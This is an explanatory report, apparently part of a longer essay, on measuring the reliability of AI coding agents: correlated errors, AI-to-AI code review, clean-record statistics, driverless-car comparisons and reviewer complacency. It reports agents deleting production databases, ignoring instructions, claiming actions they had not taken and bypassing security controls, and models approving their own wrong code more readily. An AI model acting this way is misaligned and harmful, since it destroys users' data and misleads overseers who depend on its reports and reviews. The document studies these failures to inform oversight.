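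None of the collections has a counterpart for human errors. When a developer deletes the wrong folder, there is no product to complain about and no public issue tracker for reporting colleagues' mistakes. The GitLab and Amazon errors are well known because they took down widely used services and both companies published explanations. Comparing the number of agent and human incidents would therefore mostly show differences in how they are reported. Research on failed delegation that draws on Reddit posts has the same limitation.

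### Counting sessions instead of complaints

A few users do report how many failures they had over a given period. A commenter on Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database* reported six outages in seventy days after giving Claude Code access to their systems. The first and worst was an overwritten production database, which took twelve hours to restore. The commenter still called Claude fantastic for development, but now moves finished work to production by hand. This gives a rough failure rate, but it comes from one person who chose to comment on a story about a deleted database.

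*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examines 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. This approach is more useful than collecting incidents because a researcher can calculate the share of these sessions that had a given failure, whether or not anyone reported it. Incident collections lack the total number of sessions needed for that calculation.

A sample of this size is large enough to measure common failures well. A problem that affects one session in 100 would appear about 206 times. The sample is much less informative about the rare deletions that make headlines. If an agent destroyed a production database once in 50,000 sessions, the expected number in the sample would be 0.4, with about a 66% chance of seeing none. Incident collections are better at capturing these rare disasters because they draw on a very large, though unknown, number of sessions.

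Session records also cover only what happened before the session ended. The developer with the $2,400 cloud bill had a session that looked successful for six months. Even with a failure rate per session for agents, a comparison with people would still need a failure rate for people.

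## Errors shared by many copies of one model

A failure rate per session also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. A thousand developers who each delete the wrong folder once every few years will rarely do it on the same morning. But if they all use copies of one agent, a change that causes one copy to make a mistake could cause hundreds to make it. Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together because they share a cause.

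### Why copies fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output, so any gap left by the training is present in every copy. The copies often run in the same product too, with the same tools and built-in instructions, which a provider can change for all its users in one release. Copies still don't behave identically, because a model chooses its words partly at random and each copy works on different files.

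The correlation ρ measures how strongly the failures of two copies are linked. It is 0 if one copy's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails, and 1 if they always fail together.

Princeton's reliability tracker allows a rough estimate of ρ for copies attempting the same task. Its most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistency. The score would have been about 0.49 if failures were independent and 1 if outcomes were identical. ρ is the agent's position between those two values, as a fraction of the distance from the first to the second, which is (0.85 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.7. It should be much lower for copies that work on different tasks for different users, because they share fewer causes of failure.

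Some of that 0.7 comes from task difficulty rather than the shared weights, since different models also fail at hard tasks. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request builds on the code left by the one before. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains in each group would have been less than one.

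Misleading information can also cause a shared error. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers examined a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. Every model approved the faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described behaviour the code did not have.

### Many users at once

Suppose that *n* copies each have a probability *p* of failing on a given day, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever ρ is. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

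*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Each copy adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and the term with ρ adds the effect of each pair's tendency to fail together. For 1,000 copies with a failure probability of 0.001, the expected number of failures is 1 a day. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1 if ρ is 0 and about 10 if ρ is 0.1.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between copies' failures can come from a trigger, such as a faulty tool update, that appears on about one day in 101 and gives each copy a 10% chance of failing that day. With 1,000 copies, about 100 fail on a day with the trigger, and none fail on other days. If the copies failed independently at the same average rate, at least one would fail on most days, but more than five would fail on fewer than one day in 1,000.

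In both cases, each user has a one in 1,000 chance of a failure on any given day, so the user's average loss is the same. A developer with one agent can mostly ignore whether other people's agents fail on the same day, unless the developer needs help. Alexey Grigorev recovered his course platform because Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy of the database. He might have waited much longer if a hundred other customers had needed the same help that morning.

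A company that runs all 1,000 agents has to deal with their failures alone. It might have enough staff to repair one failure a day indefinitely, but not 100 at once.

Correlation is an even bigger problem for an insurer. In the earlier example, a company had a nearly 5% chance each year of losing $200,000, and an insurer could cover thousands of such companies for a little more than the average loss. That works only if the losses are close to independent. The table uses a 4.7% chance of a claim for each company.

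| Companies insured | Expected claims per year | Standard deviation if ρ = 0 | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 7 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 470 | 21 | 670 |

If customers' losses are independent, growing from 1,000 customers to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of total claims from about 14% of expected claims to about 5%. If the correlation between customers' losses, ρ, is 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 140% however many customers the insurer adds. The insurer would then have to hold much more money in reserve, charge more, or limit how many of its customers use the same model. Nobody knows the real ρ for losses like these, which is another reason for an insurer to be cautious.

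The provider of the model is in a similar position, since a shared failure reaches all of its customers. But a shared failure is easier to trace and fix than a hundred unrelated mistakes, which would each need a separate investigation. A hundred similar complaints in one morning suggest a common cause, and a single fix can protect every customer, though it won't restore data the agents have already deleted.

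### Several agents working for one user

A developer may run several agents in parallel, each on part of a job. If their shared instructions file names the wrong server as the test server, they may all make the same mistake before anyone notices the first one. The average loss per agent is the same as if the mistakes were independent, but the losses occur together.

Another approach is to give every agent the same task and compare the answers. Taking the majority of five answers cuts a 20% error rate to about 6% if the errors are independent. But suppose every agent always fails at the same 15% of tasks and fails at the rest once in 17 attempts. The overall error rate is still 20%, and ρ is about 0.7, as in the estimate from Princeton's data. The majority of five is then wrong about 15% of the time, because voting removes nearly all of the occasional mistakes but none of the consistent ones.

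Errors may be less correlated on difficult programming work, since Claude Opus 5.5 failed at least once on most of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks it could solve. Repeated attempts can help more on such work, provided someone can recognise a successful one.

Running more agents to look for bugs may also turn up the same bugs repeatedly. *PROBE* (2026) tested how well coding agents find bugs across whole projects. Among bugs of the same type, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs the projects' maintainers had fixed. Many of the agents' findings were real bugs, so the search is still useful, but the overlap means that a second run of the same model is a poor substitute for someone who looks for different problems.

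### An agent and the model that reviews it

The AI product that writes code often reviews it too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and at least one AI had reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Some received both kinds of review. One product can offer several models, so the author and reviewer may not have been copies of the same model.

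Suppose that the author makes a mistake with probability *p*₁ and the reviewer fails with probability *p*₂. The chance that both fail on the same piece of work is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If an author and a reviewer each have a 0.1 probability of error, the chance that both fail is 1% when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% when the correlation ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, the reviewer misses 55% of the author's mistakes instead of 10%. SPAR-H, the nuclear industry's method for estimating human error, gives the same 55% for a human checker with "high dependence" on the person being checked.

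Correlation between the errors of an author and its reviewer matters to every user, including a developer with only one agent, because a reviewer that shares the author's errors misses more of them and so raises the user's average loss. Correlation between different users' agents does not change each user's average loss.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when two checkers' errors are correlated, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single checker misses it. In the example, the chance that both miss it would reach 10% only if ρ were 1. Even a reviewer that is a copy of the author will usually do better than that, because it starts from finished code and a different instruction.

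*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains how a shared error can survive testing. An agent that misreads a request may write both the code and the tests from the same misreading, so the wrong code passes. A second agent can help if it works from the original request, but it may pick up the misreading if it first reads the code or the first agent's explanation. If it is the same model, it may misread the request in the same way even without seeing either.

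Cuadron and Gupta measured how models review their own code. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired every one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without being told which model had written them.

The three GPT models each accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Two more models also accepted their own more often, but by smaller margins, and the remaining four showed no clear difference.

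Shared blind spots are only part of the explanation. The GPT models also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations (14–34%) than of other models' (45–61%), so they were more lenient towards their own code whether it was right or wrong. Whatever the cause, more wrong code gets through to a team that relies on the review to stop mistakes.

### Whether a different model helps

Models from different companies share errors too, which limits the benefit of using a reviewer from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

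| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even with company and architecture held constant. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

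These percentages are not values of ρ, because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question. Random guessing is also a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so a high rate of agreement proves little. Their measure is

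similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure used by Goel and colleagues is 0 for independent models and positive for models that agree more than their accuracy explains. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

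Nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Controlling for accuracy weakened the link but did not remove it. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

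Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. If the trend continues, better models will improve review by less than their error rates suggest. Suppose the author and the reviewer each fail 10% of the time with a ρ of 0.2, so that both fail together 2.8% of the time. If a new generation halves both error rates but ρ rises to 0.5, that figure only falls to 2.6%. These values of ρ are invented, but they illustrate why a falling error rate alone doesn't show that AI review is getting safer.

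Experiments with code suggest that the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 competitive programming problems and review the solutions without running them.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
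| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected 21 of its own 33 failures, so its errors as author and reviewer were far from perfectly correlated. Claude corrected 26 of the same 33. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three failures but broke 13 correct solutions. Using a different company's model therefore made the result worse when that model was the weaker programmer.

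In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

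In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, changing the reviewer would not have solved the problem either. Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it accepted 77% of the wrong ones, about the same share as the GPT models accepted of their own. Information from outside the models did help. When the agent received a message that hidden tests had failed and had one chance to repair the code, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The tests came from the projects' human developers, so the message did not depend on any model's judgement of the code.

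### Human errors correlate too

People's errors are also correlated, so it would be unfair to compare correlated agents with people who err independently. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification, without communicating. On a million random test cases, several versions failed on the same case significantly more often than independence would predict. Many of the shared failures came from the same difficult geometry.

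*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program good enough to enter the main test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs shared the fault of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

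Programs from different products often failed on exactly the same cases. This happened in 87 of the 158 cross-product pairs in which both programs had failures. The experiment does not show whether agents' errors are more correlated than people's, because the agents' programs had different error rates from the students' and many had no failures.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases because at least two of their members had the same fault.

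Agents may also miss some of the same defects as people. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 real code changes that had passed review but contained a defect that developers fixed later, typically after about three months. The researchers gave the original tasks to agents based on 11 models. The agents completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but only 14.8% without the defect. When the researchers described the defect, the success rate rose to 91.2%, so the agents could usually avoid it once they knew about it. The benchmark contains only defects that people had missed, so it cannot show whether agents are worse at avoiding these than the ones people catch. The results do suggest that human reviewers' errors are not fully independent of agents' errors either.

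People's mistakes can also reach millions of users at once when those users run the same software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a configuration update for Windows computers that its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as routine. The update made CrowdStrike's software read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices and disrupted hospitals and airlines, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. The crashed devices were less than 1% of all Windows devices. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

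The people at CrowdStrike made their mistake once, and identical software repeated it on every machine. A company can limit this type of failure by installing an update on a few machines first. The same precaution works for a new version of a shared model that is worse from the first day, but not for a weakness that appears only when an unusual request or a faulty tool reaches all the copies months later.

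## What a clean record proves about rare failures

A weakness that only an unusual trigger exposes does no harm until that trigger occurs, so every user of the model may have a clean record for months. Developers often rely on such records. Someone who has run an agent every day since spring and never lost a file has evidence about the agent, and a simple formula measures how strong that evidence is.

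### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, and that failures are independent. The chance of getting through *n* actions without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The larger *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, and to rule out anything higher. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

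*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The table applies the rule to an error that happens once in 50,000 actions, like the database deletions in the earlier dollar example.

| Clean actions | Chance of a record this clean if the true rate is 1 in 50,000 | Highest failure rate the record leaves open |
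|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 1 in 167 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 50,000 | 37% | 1 in 16,667 |
| 150,000 | 5% | 1 in 50,000 |

If an agent makes an error once in 50,000 actions, a developer who has watched 5,000 actions has probably never seen it, but that record is still compatible with a rate 30 times higher. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 50,000 takes about 150,000 actions without an error, or twelve and a half years at 1,000 actions a month.

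An agent whose true failure rate is exactly one in 50,000 has only a 5% chance of completing the 150,000-action test without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 670,000. A single failure during the test raises the required number of actions to about 237,000.

The rule also leaves out what the developer already knew. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher argues that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it drives. The researcher and colleagues therefore ask how much a clean driving record adds to that confidence.

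Suppose a developer thinks an agent's rate of wiping databases is equally likely to be one in 5,000 actions or one in 50,000. After 5,000 clean actions, the probability of the lower rate rises to about 71%. But if the choice is between one in 50,000 and one in 500,000, the same record raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 52%. A few months of clean work can make it unlikely that an agent is reckless, but it barely helps distinguish a fairly safe agent from a very safe one.

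### Why a personal record is weaker than the formula assumes

The formula treats every action as equally likely to fail, but most of an agent's commands read a file or run a test, and could not delete a database even if they went wrong. If only 20 of the 5,000 actions touched production, *n* is 20 for this kind of error, and the upper bound is 3/20, or 15% per production action.

Adding other people's records helps less than it seems to. If a faulty tool update causes the failures, a thousand users who each report a clean week have still seen only seven days of updates, however many commands their agents ran. Asking colleagues has a similar weakness. If five colleagues have each watched 5,000 actions, there is about a 61% chance that none of them has seen an error that occurs once in 50,000 actions.

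A record also contains only the failures that someone noticed. If a user notices a share *d* of all failures, a clean record shows that *p* × *d* is below 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate is 3/(*n* × *d*). A user who notices half of all failures needs 300,000 clean actions instead of 150,000 for the same bound.

### What users notice and remember

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared the failures users remember with those they have experienced. They first collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases of inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

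The researchers listed 23 kinds of failure and used a language model to find 6,623 examples in 4,367 of the posts. The most common was continuing without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent had not taken (10.3%).

In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users. Each began by describing a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure that fit the study, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds the researchers were studying. Each participant then read scenarios for five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. At least one participant had experienced each of the 23 kinds. Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned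 it unprompted.

Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between how often people recalled a failure and how many had experienced it was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The number of examples on Reddit was also almost uncorrelated with how many people had experienced the failure (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and reading a scenario may have led some participants to falsely remember a failure. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a developer's unaided memory of how an agent has failed.

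Participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the more serious kinds would be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, at 4.24 out of 5, and only 5 of 17 participants had experienced it. Exposing private information followed at 4.14, and only 1 of 14 had experienced it.

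These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether participants would miss such a failure. But if they are right, a personal record is least reliable for the errors that matter most. One reported leak among 14 people could mean that leaks are rare or that people seldom find out about them.

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe than those who thought it plausible but had not experienced it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues suggest that these users have found practical ways to deal with the failures. They may also have experienced only mild versions, and anyone who gave up on agents after a severe one was unlikely to be in a survey of frequent users.

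### New models, new tasks and wider access

Even if a developer has a long and accurate record, it describes only one model doing certain tasks with certain access, and any of these can change.

A new version of a model can be better or worse than the old one at the same work. Suppose the old version wipes a database once in 50,000 actions on average, and the new one once in 5,000. A developer couldn't learn of this change from a clean record with the old version, and would have about a 63% chance of losing a database within the first 5,000 actions with the new one.

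Models change too quickly for users to build a long record with each. The developer who turned off permission prompts in February 2026 had used three Claude models in about five months. At 1,000 actions a month, that pace allows at most about 3,000 actions with one model, enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The benchmark by Qu and colleagues showed that a change of product can matter too.

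After an update, it is sensible to treat the earlier record as prior confidence and give it less weight the more the model or product has changed. Throwing away the whole record after every small update would be excessive.

A clean record on one task may not count toward a new one. An agent that has made 10,000 clean code edits has no record on database migrations. The same applies to access, since an agent without a production password has had no opportunity to misuse one. Its clean record is partly a result of its restrictions, so it is a poor reason to remove them. The log of actions the sandbox blocked is more useful, because each blocked attempt shows something the agent might have done with wider access.

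### The evidence from driverless cars

The claim that a machine is safer than a person is best developed for driverless cars, because researchers can count miles driven as well as crashes.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much driving the comparison needs. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive, at 95% confidence.

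| What the driving must show | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

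The first row uses the rule of three, in which 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

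Koopman did a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week. Showing a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, or more than 20 years at that pace. Mileage then accumulated much faster, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

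Over that distance, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the remaining disputes are mostly about the benchmark.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial contact to the US regulator, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. For the IIHS comparison, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Overall, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. This result is based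 on 64 driverless Waymo crashes and varies by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects further objections from independent researchers:

- Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The company's benchmark leaves out freeways, which answers part of this objection.
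- About half of the miles in California are without passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag opens, which don't depend on passengers, are down by a similar amount.
- Remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, so the record belongs partly to them. An agent whose user keeps stepping in has the same problem.
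- The record combines many versions of the software. Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that it tests every major update, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a comparison.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo describes it as the status quo, and says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its figures therefore show that replacing the present mix of drivers would prevent injuries, but a careful, sober driver can't tell from them whether the car drives more safely than they do.

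After about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Zipper, points out that this is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. But two crashes are too few to support any conclusion, since the 95% range for Waymo's true rate runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

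The units don't match either. A collision between two human drivers that kills one person counts as one death but involves two cars, so a rate based on deaths makes human drivers look safer than a rate based on cars in fatal crashes. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees with Zipper, mainly because Waymo's rate of serious injuries is about one-tenth of the human rate. For injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, that seems right, and the IIHS study has since added an independent check. For deaths, the argument depends on whether the improvements that prevent injuries also prevent deaths. That is plausible for cars, since fatal crashes often resemble crashes that cause injuries.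 A similar inference is much less plausible for coding agents, because a low rate of ordinary bugs is weak evidence of whether an agent will use a password it was never meant to have.

### Requiring evidence before automation

Waymo's comparison with human drivers came after its cars were already on the road. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a method that requires evidence before deployment. In its setting, one AI model answers a question and a second scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a set number of rounds. An organisation has to decide what score an answer must reach, and within how many rounds, to be released without human review.

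The method compares many possible release rules. Experts check a sample of answers that these rules would have released. Suppose they have checked *R* answers for one rule and found *B* wrong. The method calculates how likely it would be to find *B* errors or fewer if the rule's true error rate were at the organisation's limit, *α*. It approves the rule only if this probability is very small. When *B* is 0, the probability is

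(1 − *α*)^*R*

which is the expression behind the rule of three. With a limit of 5%, about 60 checks without an error would be enough for a single rule at 95% confidence. The method needs more because it tests many rules at once, and one of them might pass by luck. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people handle every task.

Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports. They set the error limit at 5% and required 90% confidence that the chosen rule would meet it. After 1,000 checks, the method automated an average of 2.5% of the questions. After 5,000, it automated 24.17%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. Without any expert checks, releasing answers that repeatedly scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77–87% of the questions, but 5.7–8.2% of those answers were wrong. The answer key came from an existing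 benchmark that Cho and Sun corrected, so the test did not include the mistakes working experts would make.

On a harder set of questions, the method approved no rules at the 5% limit, even after 800 checks. The best rule was wrong only 1.48% of the time in the researchers' full calibration data, but each trial had too few relevant checks to show that the rule's error rate was below 5%. The organisation loses a rule that would have worked, but approving it would mean accepting evidence that a worse rule could also have produced.

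The number of checks needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In simulations, a rule with an error rate 5 percentage points below the limit needed 600 checks to reach its automation target reliably, while a rule 1 point below needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this steep increase.

The method has two serious limitations for an agent with production access. Its guarantee holds only while both models and their settings stay the same, so a new model requires new checks. The method also counts all errors equally, and a 5% limit is 2,500 times looser than a limit of one in 50,000. At the stricter limit, experts would have to check about 150,000 actions to approve a single rule, even if they found no mistakes.

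## Why people stop checking systems that rarely fail

An expert who checked those 150,000 actions would find almost nothing wrong, yet the calculation assumes that they examine the last action as carefully as the first. People find it very hard to stay that careful when errors are so rare. Aviation researchers noticed the problem early because automated cockpits left pilots watching systems that were nearly always right. Many of the classic experiments use simulated flight.

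### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant and therefore missing some of them. Most definitions require that a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*).

Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to make omission errors, when they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, when they follow its bad advice. A developer who stops reading an agent's changes after a month of good results may be complacent. It would be a commission error to let the agent delete "prod-db-2" because the agent described it as a test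 database.

The usual explanation is that attention is limited, so people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working reliably. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

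Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But looking isn't enough to prevent complacency. Two research teams moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, and people still became complacent.

### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiments are in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people each flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, they had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervise an automatic system that monitored four gauges, all at the same time.

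*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), had already described this experiment. A gauge went wrong sixteen times every ten minutes. The automatic system usually detected and corrected the fault, but when it didn't, the person had ten seconds to press a key. The researchers had told all 24 participants that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. For half the participants, the system caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9.

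People detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, where supervising the gauges was their only job, people detected about 97% of the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

Average reliability was the same in both groups, so the difference came from how steady the system was. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a steady system early and then stop revising it. Oddly, participants whose system missed seven faults in every block were about as complacent as those whose system missed two. But each subgroup had only six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

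Other experiments did find that reliability affects how well people monitor automation. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied the automation's reliability and found that people caught more of its failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the monitoring by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found more complacency with highly reliable systems, particularly when nobody had explained the system's behaviour to its users.

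### Fewer errors, but a smaller share caught

If people catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, some of the improvement is lost. The share of actions with an error that nobody catches is

undetected errors = error rate × miss rate

Suppose that an agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Then 0.10 × 0.20, or 2.0%, of all changes contain an undetected error. A new model cuts the error rate to 2%, but the reviewer now seldom finds anything and catches only 30% of the errors, so 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4%, of all changes contain an undetected error. An 80% drop in errors has reduced undetected errors by only 30%.

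| | Errors per 1,000 changes | Share caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, careful reviewer | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| New agent, equally careful reviewer | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| New agent, less careful reviewer | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| New agent, no review | 20 | 0% | 20 |

Without review, the new agent lets through exactly as many errors as the old one did with a careful reviewer. A team that drops review at this point saves the reviewer's time but is no safer than before.

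If the new agent errs *k* times less often, undetected errors fall only if the miss rate grows by a factor of less than *k*, so a team with excellent reviewers has the most to lose. If the reviewer had caught 90% of the old agent's errors, only 10 per 1,000 changes would have got through, and the 14 that now get through would be an increase. Undetected errors also rise with the number of changes. If the new agent makes twice as many, the less careful reviewer misses 28 errors in the time it used to take to miss 20.

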